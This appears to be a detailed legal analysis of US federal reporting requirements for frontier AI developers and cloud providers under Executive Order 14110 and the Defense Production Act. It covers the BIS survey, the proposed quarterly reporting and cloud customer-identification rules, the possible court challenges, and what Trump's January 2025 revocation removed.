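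Most recipients were probably in the first position. Extensions were usually limited to two weeks, so an answer to the January 2024 survey still outstanding in January 2025 would have been many months late. BIS would have had ample time to issue a subpoena, and there is no public sign that it did. The Philadelphia Inquirer's statement that the requirement was "still in effect" until the day of the revocation would be correct if the form contained a continuing instruction, or if BIS had sent a further, unannounced request.

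BIS could send another round of questions at any time in 2024, because it had a standing clearance, regulations in force and a list of companies. It may have sent one privately, since it did not publicize the first survey until months after sending it. But the anniversary statements from the White House and Commerce do not mention a second round.

BIS left models trained primarily on biological sequence data, which had their own lower threshold, out of the reporting rule. It wrote in September 2024 that a separate survey would address them, but gave no date. There is no public sign that BIS sent that survey before Biden left office. A developer of a biological model above the lower threshold may therefore never have had to report it, unless BIS had included the company in the January survey.

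## Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reporting duty

No court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act (DPA) let the government require reports from AI developers. The January 2024 survey was probably lawful, because it resembled surveys that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had run for decades. The quarterly reports that BIS proposed in September 2024 had a weaker legal basis. If the critics were right that the DPA authorized neither, a developer that refused to answer the survey would have had a good defense in court, and Trump's revocation ended a demand that had never been legally binding.

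### The case against the duty

Critics most often objected that Congress wrote the DPA to keep the armed forces supplied in an emergency. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, raised this with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at a budget hearing in June 2024. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), he said that Congress had intended the Act for wartime, to secure munitions supplies, but that the country was not at war and the developers had "nothing to do with our defense supply chain". Raimondo answered that "it's not tanks and missiles", but that AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones were all technology in the modern world.

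Raimondo did not explain in her answer which power in the Act covered the reports. The foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, replied that the Act exists to raise production when critical defense goods run short, whereas AI was not running short and the reports would not produce more of it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had made a similar point in *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (Chatterjee and Bordelon, 2024), saying that the Act was about production, as its title shows, "and not restriction". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who did not oppose all AI laws and was helping to draft some at the time, said in the same article that there was no national emergency on AI.

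Critics also argued that the reports were a form of regulation. Mehra read section 705, which ties information to "the enforcement or administration" of the DPA, as allowing the government to ask only questions whose answers would help it use the Act for defense supply. Mehra thought the answers would mostly help officials design future AI rules, and pointed to the order's concerns about fraud, bias, lost jobs and the labeling of AI-generated content. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology nonprofit, told a House hearing in March 2024 that the order would let the government surveil a whole industry for risks unrelated to production, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The twenty states that joined the Utah Attorney General's letter argued that a president may use the Act to order production of military materials but not to supervise the development of a technology.

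The duty's duration was also a problem. An ordinary industry study ends when the government has its answers. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation complained that BIS's proposed rule would instead make reporting "ongoing and indefinite". Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the March hearing, said the new powers had "no logical sunset" and called this use of the Act "quite frankly illegal".

Finally, critics said that Congress had never authorized anyone to regulate AI. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, testified that the administration had rushed to regulate without a distinct delegation of power. Representative Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, defended Biden by saying that "this is not a serious Congress" and that somebody had to act. After *Youngstown*, the steel mills case, Biden's lawyers still needed a power that Congress had already granted,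 though Connolly's complaint about Congress may have been fair.

### The case for it

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act was a strong candidate for the legal basis of the reporting duty. Two years before Biden's order, James Baker, a former federal judge, examined the section in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He wrote that "Section 705 is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong" (Baker, 2021). He thought the government could use it to collect information about AI research and to forecast breakthroughs. But he also expected "challenge and controversy" if the government questioned companies outside the traditional defense industry, and he advised officials to test the limits of the law before a crisis.

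Section 705 does not require a war, an emergency or a shortage. The Act's shortage test is in Title III, which lets the president finance production through loans, purchases and subsidies. In *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, Levin (2025) explained to Congress on behalf of the Congressional Research Service that, before using those powers, the president must normally find that industry cannot otherwise supply something essential to the national defense in time. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation in effect applied this test to a request for information, which is a mistake because the government often has to ask companies about supply before it can know whether there is a shortage.

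The Act's definition of "national defense" has grown a great deal since the Korean War. The 1950 version covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly concerned with the national defense", so Obernolte's description of a law about munitions in wartime would have been incomplete even then. By 1992 the definition included energy production, stockpiling and space. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems and assets whose loss would debilitate national security, the economy or public health.

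Mehra doubted that AI models count as critical infrastructure, because presidents have historically used the Act to meet tangible needs. But a model that can find and exploit software flaws could affect the protection of infrastructure, such as a power grid, without being infrastructure itself. BIS made little use of this argument. Its September 2024 notice in the Federal Register quoted the first sentence of the statutory definition but left out the second, which contains the words "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, which supported the proposal, suggested adding critical infrastructure to the rule's stated background.

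Presidents of both parties have used the DPA for purposes that have little to do with weapons. Gerald Ford used it to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Jimmy Carter used it to fund research into synthetic fuels. After the hurricanes of 2017, during Trump's first term, the federal disaster agency issued 515 priority orders and contracts for work such as housing and electrical repairs. Trump used the Act to obtain ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Biden used it in 2022 to relieve a shortage of infant formula. Bullock also cites its use to supply natural gas to California in the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to block Chinese acquisitions of American semiconductor companies.

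These cases are better evidence about the meaning of "national defense" than about section 705, because the presidents were using other powers in the Act. Baker connects the California episode with a provision specifically about energy supplies, and a separate section covers the review of foreign acquisitions. Repeated use also does not prove that a use was lawful. Mehra considers both the infant formula order and Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic to be abuses. Courts have rarely had the chance to settle such disputes. Baker found that most of the leading cases outside foreign investment date from the 1950s.

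Past surveys under section 705 are closer precedents. BIS and its predecessors surveyed rare earth elements, the C-17 military transport aircraft, underwater acoustics, satellite imagery and, in 1994, AI. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he warned that using section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" in the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. He evidently thought the wording allowed such use, even though he objected to it.

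In September 2024, BIS argued that the defense industry would come to depend on dual-use foundation models. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to improve accuracy and maneuverability, and makers of satellites and radar used it to filter out noise. More capable models could let these products do more, so BIS said the government needed to know how many companies were building such models and whether it should stimulate more development. The government also needed test results, because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use. It needed details of companies' security because an adversary might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces relied on.

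These reasons connect the questions to powers that the DPA grants, especially the power to finance production. BIS's last reason is weaker. BIS wanted to know about dangerous capabilities partly so that the government could ensure "adequate safeguards" against theft or misuse by foreign adversaries and others. The government might pay for safeguards under Title III, but if it meant to require them, the reports would serve a regulatory program that the Act does not obviously authorize.

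Later events supported BIS's forecast. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to an excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026). The threat is strong evidence that such a developer has some connection to the defense supply chain. It does not settle what section 705 allowed in 2024, because compelling a company to supply a product is a different and more intrusive power than asking it questions.

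Mehra does accept that section 705's wording gives the president significant discretion over reporting, and thinks courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order would need a concrete link to defense capabilities, a specific threat and measures tied to tangible defense needs. On this view, much depends on why the government wants the information. The passages Mehra quotes about bias, jobs and labeling come from the general opening sections of Executive Order 14110. But section 4.2(a) itself refers to the availability of safe and reliable AI for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure, and BIS's notice is almost entirely about defense.

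### One survey or reports without end

The January 2024 survey had most of the features of an ordinary BIS survey. A Commerce spokesperson told Chatterjee and Bordelon that the reporting requirement was an "information-gathering exercise" to help the department understand current practices for a limited set of advanced models. That is close to the purpose of an industry study.

The survey was not a perfect fit as an industry study, because BIS later described the answers as meeting Biden's order and not as material for an assessment of the AI industry. That mismatch matters less because Congress wrote in 2003 that the power to collect information "includes" industry studies, which implies that the power extends further. Individual questions might have been easier to challenge. If BIS did ask about pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators, as comments from the trade association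 SIIA suggest, a company could have argued that those questions had little to do with defense production. A judge who agreed could have excused the company from answering them and left the rest of the survey in force.

The proposed quarterly reports departed further from past practice. They would have been due without BIS first sending a survey, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024). BIS called the reporting an "ongoing assessment" of the industry, but Bullock, who thought the rule lawful, acknowledged that the information BIS requested and its reasons for requesting it might change over time.

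The statute does not clearly forbid this, since section 705 allows for regular reports as well as single ones. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had already recommended regular surveys of specific industries under existing powers (CNAS, 2021). Mace, who complained that the duty had no sunset, also overlooked the one in the Act. Section 705 was due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it, and the reporting duty could hardly have continued without it.

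The open-ended questions were harder to justify under the DPA. A judge can compare a finished questionnaire with its stated purpose, but the proposed rule said that BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the topics it listed, so nobody could know in advance whether every future question would serve the DPA. The basic duty to report large training runs and computing clusters would probably have survived a court challenge, since the government would have learned from the reports who was building these models and with what equipment. The critics' case would have become stronger the further BIS moved from collecting those facts toward judging whether a developer's safety measures were good enough.

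### How much a court would have deferred

While BIS was preparing its rule, the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge federal agencies. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Chatterjee and Bordelon in January 2024 that ending this doctrine could have a "potentially huge" impact on Biden's order, because a single judge could then invalidate what an agency had done. The Court ended it on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about fishing rules.

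After *Loper Bright*, a judge would have decided independently what "national defense" means and whether reports on AI safety help to administer the Act, without deferring to BIS's interpretation merely because it was reasonable. But the Court also recognized that Congress sometimes deliberately gives the executive discretion, and it gave "appropriate" as an example of language that does so. Section 705 covers whatever is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". A judge would still have had to determine the limits of that discretion, but the president would have had the choice within them.

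Mehra looked for those limits in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court decision about an order that President Bill Clinton had issued under a similarly broad statute on government purchasing. Mehra reads the decision as requiring a president to show a clear "nexus", or connection, between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. The decision supports that rule less than Mehra suggests, because the court struck down Clinton's order for conflicting with federal labor law. Still, a judge would very likely have asked for some connection, and BIS tried to show one by describing the defense industry's needs.

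The major questions doctrine might have helped the critics more. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute that does not clearly grant it. Mehra argued that detailed disclosures could be costly and delay products, but had no figures for the cost. Mehra cited the 694 AI bills that legislators in 45 states introduced in 2024 as evidence of political significance.

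The reporting duty was small by comparison. BIS estimated that its rule would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, the most that BIS thought exceeded the thresholds, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. A court would have had much more reason to invoke the doctrine if Commerce had tried to license models under section 705. Mehra also observes that statutes touching the president's own powers over foreign affairs are less vulnerable to the doctrine, which gave BIS another reason to frame the reports as a defense matter.

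### Who could have sued

No company or trade group appears to have challenged the survey in court. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued on 26 January 2024, the day BIS sent the survey, but it sued under the Freedom of Information Act, although Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024) makes the suit sound like an attack on the order. The foundation had requested records on Biden's use of the DPA the previous November and had received no response. Winning would have given it those records but would not have affected the reporting duty.

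Carl Szabo, general counsel of the trade association NetChoice, predicted "a swift rebuke from the courts" once someone challenged the requirement, and lobbyists hinted that they might bring a challenge when Commerce began using its new authority. But a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury, and the survey burdened only the companies that received it. NetChoice could have sued on behalf of a member that had received the survey. The twenty states would have struggled to show an injury, because nobody had asked them to report anything. The proposed reporting rule would also have been hard to challenge, because courts generally review only final rules.

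The recipient of a reporting demand could have sued first, since the DPA gives federal district courts jurisdiction over disputes under the Act and the power to issue injunctions, or refused to answer and contested the demand when the government tried to enforce it. Baker had predicted at least six kinds of challenge to new uses of the DPA. Besides arguments about national defense and the wording of the statute, they included claims under the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments and a claim that the government had lost a power by not using it. This last claim would have been hopeless against section 705, because BIS used that section routinely.

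The leading developers showed no sign of wanting to dispute the legal basis for the reporting duty. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting itself. According to Bullock, Anthropic's comment on the reporting rule asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI". Those words closely follow section 4.2(a), so OpenAI was in effect asking BIS to keep to the purpose that Biden had tied to the DPA. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents a much wider range of businesses, also focused on practical matters, asking BIS to keep the reports confidential and to clarify whether companies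 must report the same computing cluster again each quarter.

Bullock concluded in October 2024 that a lawsuit was unlikely, and the comments support that. They are weaker evidence that the duty was lawful, because the leading laboratories had already promised to share similar information voluntarily and had little to gain from a public dispute with the government. Reporting also carried little legal risk, because the DPA protects companies from liability for complying with a rule or order under the Act, even if a court later declares it invalid.

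## The proposed rule on quarterly reporting, September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafted the reporting rule to make its questioning of AI developers permanent, with a notice due every quarter. It published the draft on 11 September 2024 and had not issued a final version when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The rule was never binding, but the draft remains the fullest public account of what BIS wanted developers to report.

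### Who would have had to report

The proposed rule would have added one section, 702.7, to the regulations governing BIS's compulsory surveys. It would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", which the Federal Register notice defines as US citizens and lawful permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. It did not exempt universities or nonprofit laboratories. It would have covered the US-incorporated subsidiary of a developer organized abroad, but not the developer itself.

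A covered person would have had to notify BIS if it did either of the following, or planned to do so within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations for any AI model;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training and network links of more than 300 gigabits per second between its machines.

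BIS called these "applicable activities". The draft also told companies to count two operations each time a neural network multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what such networks compute. Without that instruction, one developer could have reported twice as many operations as another for an identical run.

BIS said it meant the rule to cover dual-use foundation models, but the trigger in the draft applied to "any AI model", so a very large model built for one narrow task would also have required a notice.

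The draft's threshold also applied to a single training run, whereas the order's default threshold applied to all the computation used to train a model. A developer that trained a model in several stages, each below 10^26 operations, might have argued that no run crossed the threshold. BIS could have answered that the draft defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning. But the draft did not specify whether developers had to add the stages together.

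### A different definition of a cluster

BIS changed the order's default definition of a large computing cluster in three ways.

| Condition | Order's default | Proposed section 702.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Network links between machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location | A single data center | No condition |
| Theoretical maximum for AI training | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |

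The higher minimum network speed would have excluded some clusters that met the default. Dropping the location condition could have added others, because a company can join machines at several sites into one system. This second effect is less certain because the draft still required "data center networking", and an owner might have argued that a link between two cities doesn't qualify.

Some chips run faster when they can skip zeros in the data, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed. Because the draft said "without sparsity," an owner would have used the lower speed rating.

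BIS was inconsistent about whether it had changed the order's technical conditions. In its request for comments, it wrote that it had included them, but then presented the new cluster figures as proposed updates. Section 702.7 of the proposed rule contains only the new figures. Because these were only proposed, they did not replace the order's defaults, so the 100-gigabit test appears to have remained the order's definition until the revocation.

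### The quarterly cycle

Notices would have been due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each would have had to identify the applicable activities the company planned for the next six months, so a notice due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. Because the periods overlapped, a company that planned far enough ahead would have reported the same training run at least twice before starting it.

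The notice could have been short. BIS would have replied with detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. The draft set no deadline for BIS to send them. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have had 14 calendar days to resubmit it, and BIS could have kept returning it until it was complete. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company would have had seven calendar days to respond. This was the only step for which the draft expressly allowed a company to request more time.

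BIS's questions had to cover four topics. Three came from section 4.2(a)(i) of the order (training, model weights and red-team results). The fourth was "other information" about safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. BIS added this fourth topic, by far the broadest, but presented it as one the order required.

The draft's list of topics also omitted the location and total computing power of each large cluster, both of which section 4.2(a)(ii) called for. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was not exhaustive. But a data center owner that trained no models would have found little in the draft about what it would most likely have to report.

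A company would not have needed BIS's approval to begin training, and it could have started a run while still answering questions about it. If a company planned and began a run between two quarterly dates, BIS would have learned of it only after training had started.

For each of the seven quarters after its last notice of an applicable activity, a company would also have had to email BIS a statement that it had none to report. A company whose only applicable activity was buying one large cluster might have sent a single notice, then seven such statements over the next 21 months.

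In its explanation of the rule, BIS instead described these statements as confirmations that there were no "additions, updates, or changes" since the last report. The difference could have mattered to a company that had finished training a model and then changed how it guarded the model's weights. The company could have stated that it had no applicable activities under the text of section 702.7, but it would have had a change to report under BIS's explanation.

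### A training run planned for May 2025

Suppose in January 2025 a US developer is planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. The run will start on 1 May on a cluster the developer already owns, which has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. If the cluster averages 40 percent of that speed, the run will take about 58 days and end in late June.

If the rule had been final and in effect, the developer would first have had to report this run on 15 January 2025. The notice due on the previous quarterly date, 15 October 2024, would have covered plans only up to 15 April 2025. The January notice would have covered plans up to 15 July, so it would have had to include the run. The table shows the rest of the cycle, assuming that BIS sends its questions a week later and that the developer plans no other large run or cluster.

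| Date | What a final rule would have required |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | An email notifying BIS of the run planned for May |
| 22 January | Nothing from the developer; BIS sends its questions |
| 21 February | Answers to all the questions |
| 15 April | A second notice, because the run is still ahead |
| 15 July 2025 to 15 January 2027 | Seven quarterly statements that the developer has no applicable activities |

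On 15 January, then, the developer would have had to send one email but no test results, which it would not have had anyway because the model did not yet exist. Even if BIS had replied at once, the developer's answers would not have been due until 14 February, after the revocation.

The entry for 15 July is based on the text of section 702.7, under which a notice identifies planned activities. But BIS says in its explanation that quarterly reports would also cover activities "that occurred during that quarter". On that reading, the developer would have had to report the completed run in July, and the seven statements would have begun in October. BIS would have needed to resolve this discrepancy before companies could rely on the schedule.

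The proposal required nothing of this developer on 15 January 2025. The developer did not have to send the email, keep records for a future report or tell BIS that the run existed. It also had not missed a deadline on 15 October 2024, although that date appears in the draft's calendar and fell four days after the comment period closed.

Readers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release of 9 September 2024 could easily have thought the proposed rule was already binding. BIS announced a "new mandatory reporting requirement" and wrote that the rule "requires" developers to provide detailed reports. In the same release, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was more careful, saying the rule "would help" the department keep pace with AI. BIS also wrote that the information was vital for ensuring that AI systems "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the proposed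 rule contained no such standards.

### What BIS still had to do

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. BIS particularly wanted views on how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the sensitive information, and where it should set the thresholds. A final rule could have differed from the draft on all of these. Anthropic had requested reports twice a year, which would have replaced the quarterly schedule.

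AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed in a copy collected on 15 November. BIS had yet to respond to the comments and publish a final text. The White House's regulatory office would have reviewed that text before publication because BIS had classed the rule as a significant regulatory action.

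Commerce had done some of the preparatory work for the rule. It had certified that the rule would not significantly affect many small businesses, and BIS thought its existing paperwork clearance for surveys would cover the reports without any change to the clearance's overall estimates.

With the usual 30-day wait between publication and effect, BIS would have had to publish the final rule by 21 December 2024 for it to bind anyone by 20 January. With a 60-day wait, the deadline would have been 21 November, less than six weeks after comments closed. This schedule was tight but not unheard-of. BIS took about four months to propose and finish its general survey regulations in 2015, and the revocation came a little over four months after the proposed reporting rule was published.

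Whether BIS had to observe the 30-day wait depends on which statute governed the procedure. The wait is part of the Administrative Procedure Act's ordinary process for federal regulations. But section 709 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), 50 U.S.C. 4559, exempts regulations issued under the DPA from the ordinary rulemaking provisions and substitutes a similar process. The agency must publish the regulation and allow at least 30 days for comment, consistent with the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for public notice. It must consider every comment and include written responses when it publishes the final version.

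BIS did not mention section 709 in its notice. It cited the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) only in a standard passage about small businesses and when telling readers where to find a summary of the proposal. Neither citation shows that BIS thought the APA's ordinary rulemaking process applied. Section 709 keeps the APA's requirement to provide a summary, and the 30-day comment period matches the DPA's minimum.

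Section 709 is the better answer, because BIS was using the DPA to create the reporting duty. On that view, BIS could perhaps have put a final rule into effect sooner than 30 days after publishing it, but it still had to issue one. The DPA lets an agency issue a temporary regulation without prior comment if it publishes a finding that urgent and compelling circumstances exist, but BIS made no such finding. Section 709's exemption also does not cover the APA's separate chapter on judicial review, so companies could still have challenged a final rule in court as arbitrary or beyond BIS's powers.

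### After the revocation

At the end of 2024, BIS was still planning to finish the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), published on 30 December, shows the reporting rule at the "Final Rule Stage" in the fall edition of the Unified Agenda, the government's regularly published list of regulations that federal agencies are working on.

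The rule was still at that stage in the next edition of the agenda, the first under Trump. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) included it in a list printed that September, more than seven months after the revocation. BIS had evidently kept the rule in its plans after Trump revoked the order behind it and froze new rules on the same day.

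The listing does not show that Trump's officials wanted to adopt the rule. The Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions-2026* (2026) defines the final rule stage as covering items whose next step is a final rule, an interim final rule or "other final action". The same BIS list in 2025 included a plan to rescind Biden's rule on exports of AI chips, so the category included rules the administration meant to undo as well as rules it meant to issue. BIS may also have carried the entry over without deciding what to do with it. The agenda does not oblige agencies to follow their plans or impose any duty on companies.

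According to LeadingAge (2026), an association of service providers for older people, the government posted the next agenda online on 3 July 2026 and published it in the Federal Register on 14 August. The Department of Commerce's accompanying *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* contains no sign that BIS was actively pursuing the reporting rule. It lists three BIS regulations as the most important for the year: one on AI export controls, one on copper tariffs and one on drones. BIS also planned changes to the group of regulations that would have contained section 702.7, but the statement's only example is the copper process.

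The statement covers only leading priorities, so the omission does not mean that BIS had withdrawn the rule. Agencies often publish a notice in the Federal Register when they withdraw a proposal, and the agenda has a category for completed and withdrawn items. BIS does not appear to have published such a notice for the reporting rule, though it could have dropped the rule quietly.

The regulations themselves are clearer evidence that BIS had not adopted the proposed rule. On 20 July 2026, the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, listed only sections 702.1 to 702.6 in part 702. These are general survey regulations that predate the proposal. The eCFR is not the official legal text, but a final rule in effect by then should have appeared there as section 702.7.

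If BIS did leave the proposal open, it could in principle revive it, but it would first have to rewrite much of the justification. The draft describes quarterly reporting as a requirement "under" Biden's order and would have added that order to the list of legal authorities for part 702. BIS could still cite the DPA and the 2012 order that delegated the power to collect information, but it would need a new reason for using that power on AI developers. It would probably also need another round of comments, since the public last commented on the thresholds and schedule in October 2024.

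## The proposed rule on foreign customers of cloud providers, January 2024

Trump's revocation weakened the cloud rule less than the reporting rule, because part of the cloud rule was based on Executive Order 13984, which Trump himself had signed on 19 January 2021. That order was the source of the rule's checks on foreign customers and its special measures, a power to restrict particular customers or countries. Biden's order supplied the reports on AI training and the requirements for foreign resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined these in a proposed rule published on 29 January 2024, but it had not issued a final version by 20 January 2025, so providers had no duties under the rule on that day.

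### Customer checks

The draft defined a cloud provider as any US person offering a product that supplies processing, storage, networks or similar resources and lets customers run software of their choice. The definition included US resellers but not foreign subsidiaries of US companies, because several commenters had argued that covering the subsidiaries would go beyond Trump's 2021 order.

Every provider would have had to write and follow a Customer Identification Program. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, a law firm's note, compares these programs to some financial institutions' anti-money-laundering programs. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect the same kinds of details that Biden's order listed for resellers' customers, such as name, address and means of payment. It would then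 have had to check them, using documents or other methods, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was.

The same checks would have applied to the customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25 percent of it. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, and to certify to Commerce every year that their programs were up to date. Anyone located in the United States would have counted as a US person, so a foreign student renting chips while in Boston would not have been a foreign customer.

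The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left national identification numbers out of the proposed rule. Trump's Executive Order 13984, which BIS was carrying out, lists them among the records that providers must keep, but BIS thought that verifying them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

US providers would have had to ensure that their foreign resellers had programs of their own. If Commerce asked for a reseller's program, the provider would have had ten days to supply a copy. If a provider received evidence that a reseller had no program or was making no good-faith effort to prevent misuse, it would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

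A provider could have asked the Secretary of Commerce to exempt it from the customer checks if it showed that it had a good program for deterring abuse. Exempt providers would still have had to report on AI training.

The trade association i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that the proposal had "fatal flaws". It said the definition of cloud services was so vague that it could cover virtually any online service that lets users input information. This is an exaggeration, because people who use a webmail or shopping site cannot run their own software there. But the complaint had some basis, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written that the definition covered content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, whose customers often don't run their own software either. BIS estimated that companies would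 spend about 245,000 hours in total setting up their programs.

### Reports on AI training

Section 7.308 of the draft would have required providers to report "covered transactions". These were transactions by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. These capabilities included discovering software vulnerabilities, choosing targets and generating disinformation. Providers would have had to report such transactions even if they did not suspect the customer of planning an attack. The reports would have partly filled a gap in the later reporting rule, which did not cover developers organized abroad.

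A transaction could be reportable even if the customer paid no cash for computing time. In one of BIS's examples, a US company invests in a foreign company, partly by giving it credits for the US company's computing infrastructure, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model. In another example, a US company agrees to train a model that does not initially meet the technical conditions. The transaction becomes reportable when changes during training give the company reason to believe that the model will meet them.

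BIS did not specify in the draft how large a model had to be to trigger reporting, and it left the default threshold from Biden's order out of the definition. Commerce would instead have set the technical conditions in interpretive rules published in the Federal Register. BIS said that each determination by the Secretary would be a "binding interpretation", which is odd because an agency's interpretive rules ordinarily explain existing duties and cannot create new ones. A provider could have argued that Commerce had to seek public comment on the threshold because that figure would determine who had to report.

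A provider would have had to report a covered transaction once it had "knowledge" of it. BIS took this term from its export control regulations, where it includes being aware of a high probability that something exists or will happen. BIS could have inferred such awareness if a provider had consciously disregarded the facts or willfully avoided learning them. The provider would also have had to tell Commerce what tools it used to detect covered training runs.

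Each report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the practices for protecting the model weights. It would also have covered any security incident in the previous four years that gave someone unauthorized access to model weights or source code. BIS estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average. That seems low for so much information, especially since only the customer would have had some of it.

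The provider would have had 15 calendar days to report, counted from the transaction or from learning of it. A foreign reseller would have had the same 15 days to report to its US provider, which would have had to file the report with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Suppose a company in Singapore agrees with a Malaysian reseller on 1 March to train a covered model on American cloud services. The reseller's report would be due on 16 March and the provider's on 31 March. But if the reseller first learned on 10 April how large the model was, the provider's deadline would already have passed, because the 30 days ran only from the transaction. Providers would also have had 15 days to answer follow-up questions from Commerce and 15 days to correct a report after discovering a mistake.

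BIS softened Biden's demand that providers cut off any foreign reseller that did not report. A provider that found a reseller breaking the rules would first have had to notify it and ask for proof that it was complying or had fixed the problem. The provider would have had to suspend service only if the reseller still failed to comply.

### Special measures and penalties

The special measures would have let the Secretary prohibit US providers from opening or keeping certain accounts, or impose conditions on those accounts. The Secretary could have applied them to customers in a foreign country if a significant number of people there were obtaining American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or were offering services that others used for it. The Secretary could also have applied them to a single foreign person with a pattern of doing either. A measure would have lapsed after 365 days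 unless the Secretary extended it.

BIS gave inconsistent dates for when a special measure would start. In its explanation of the proposed rule, it wrote that the Secretary's determination would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the text of the rule, the measure would have taken effect immediately, but providers would have had 180 days to comply. Trump's 2021 order separately bars any special measure until 180 days after Commerce issues final regulations on customer checks. Even if BIS had issued those regulations on the day of the revocation, no special measure could have applied before 19 July 2025.

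The proposed penalties were much heavier than those for ignoring a BIS survey. The civil penalty could have reached $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $50 million training contract, that would have been $100 million. A willful violation could have brought a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Trump's 2021 order does not mention penalties, so BIS took these from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

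### What the revocation took away

Both orders used IEEPA, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate or block many transactions involving foreigners and require records and reports about them. Both relied on the emergency that President Obama declared over malicious cyber activity from abroad in Executive Order 13694 on 1 April 2015. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden reported his AI order to Congress as a further step to deal with that emergency. Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025 but did not end the emergency.

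Two months later, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (Trump, 2025) extended the emergency for another year. The notice lists the orders that presidents had issued to address the emergency and records that Biden's AI order had been revoked. It lists Executive Order 13984 without such a remark, which is good evidence that this order was still in force on 27 March 2025. There is no public sign that Trump has revoked it since. However, the extension ran only to 1 April 2026, and BIS would need another extension to use IEEPA for the cloud rule after that date.

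| Part of the draft | Source | What the revocation removed | Could the 2021 order support it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by US providers | Executive Order 13984, section 1 | Nothing | Yes |
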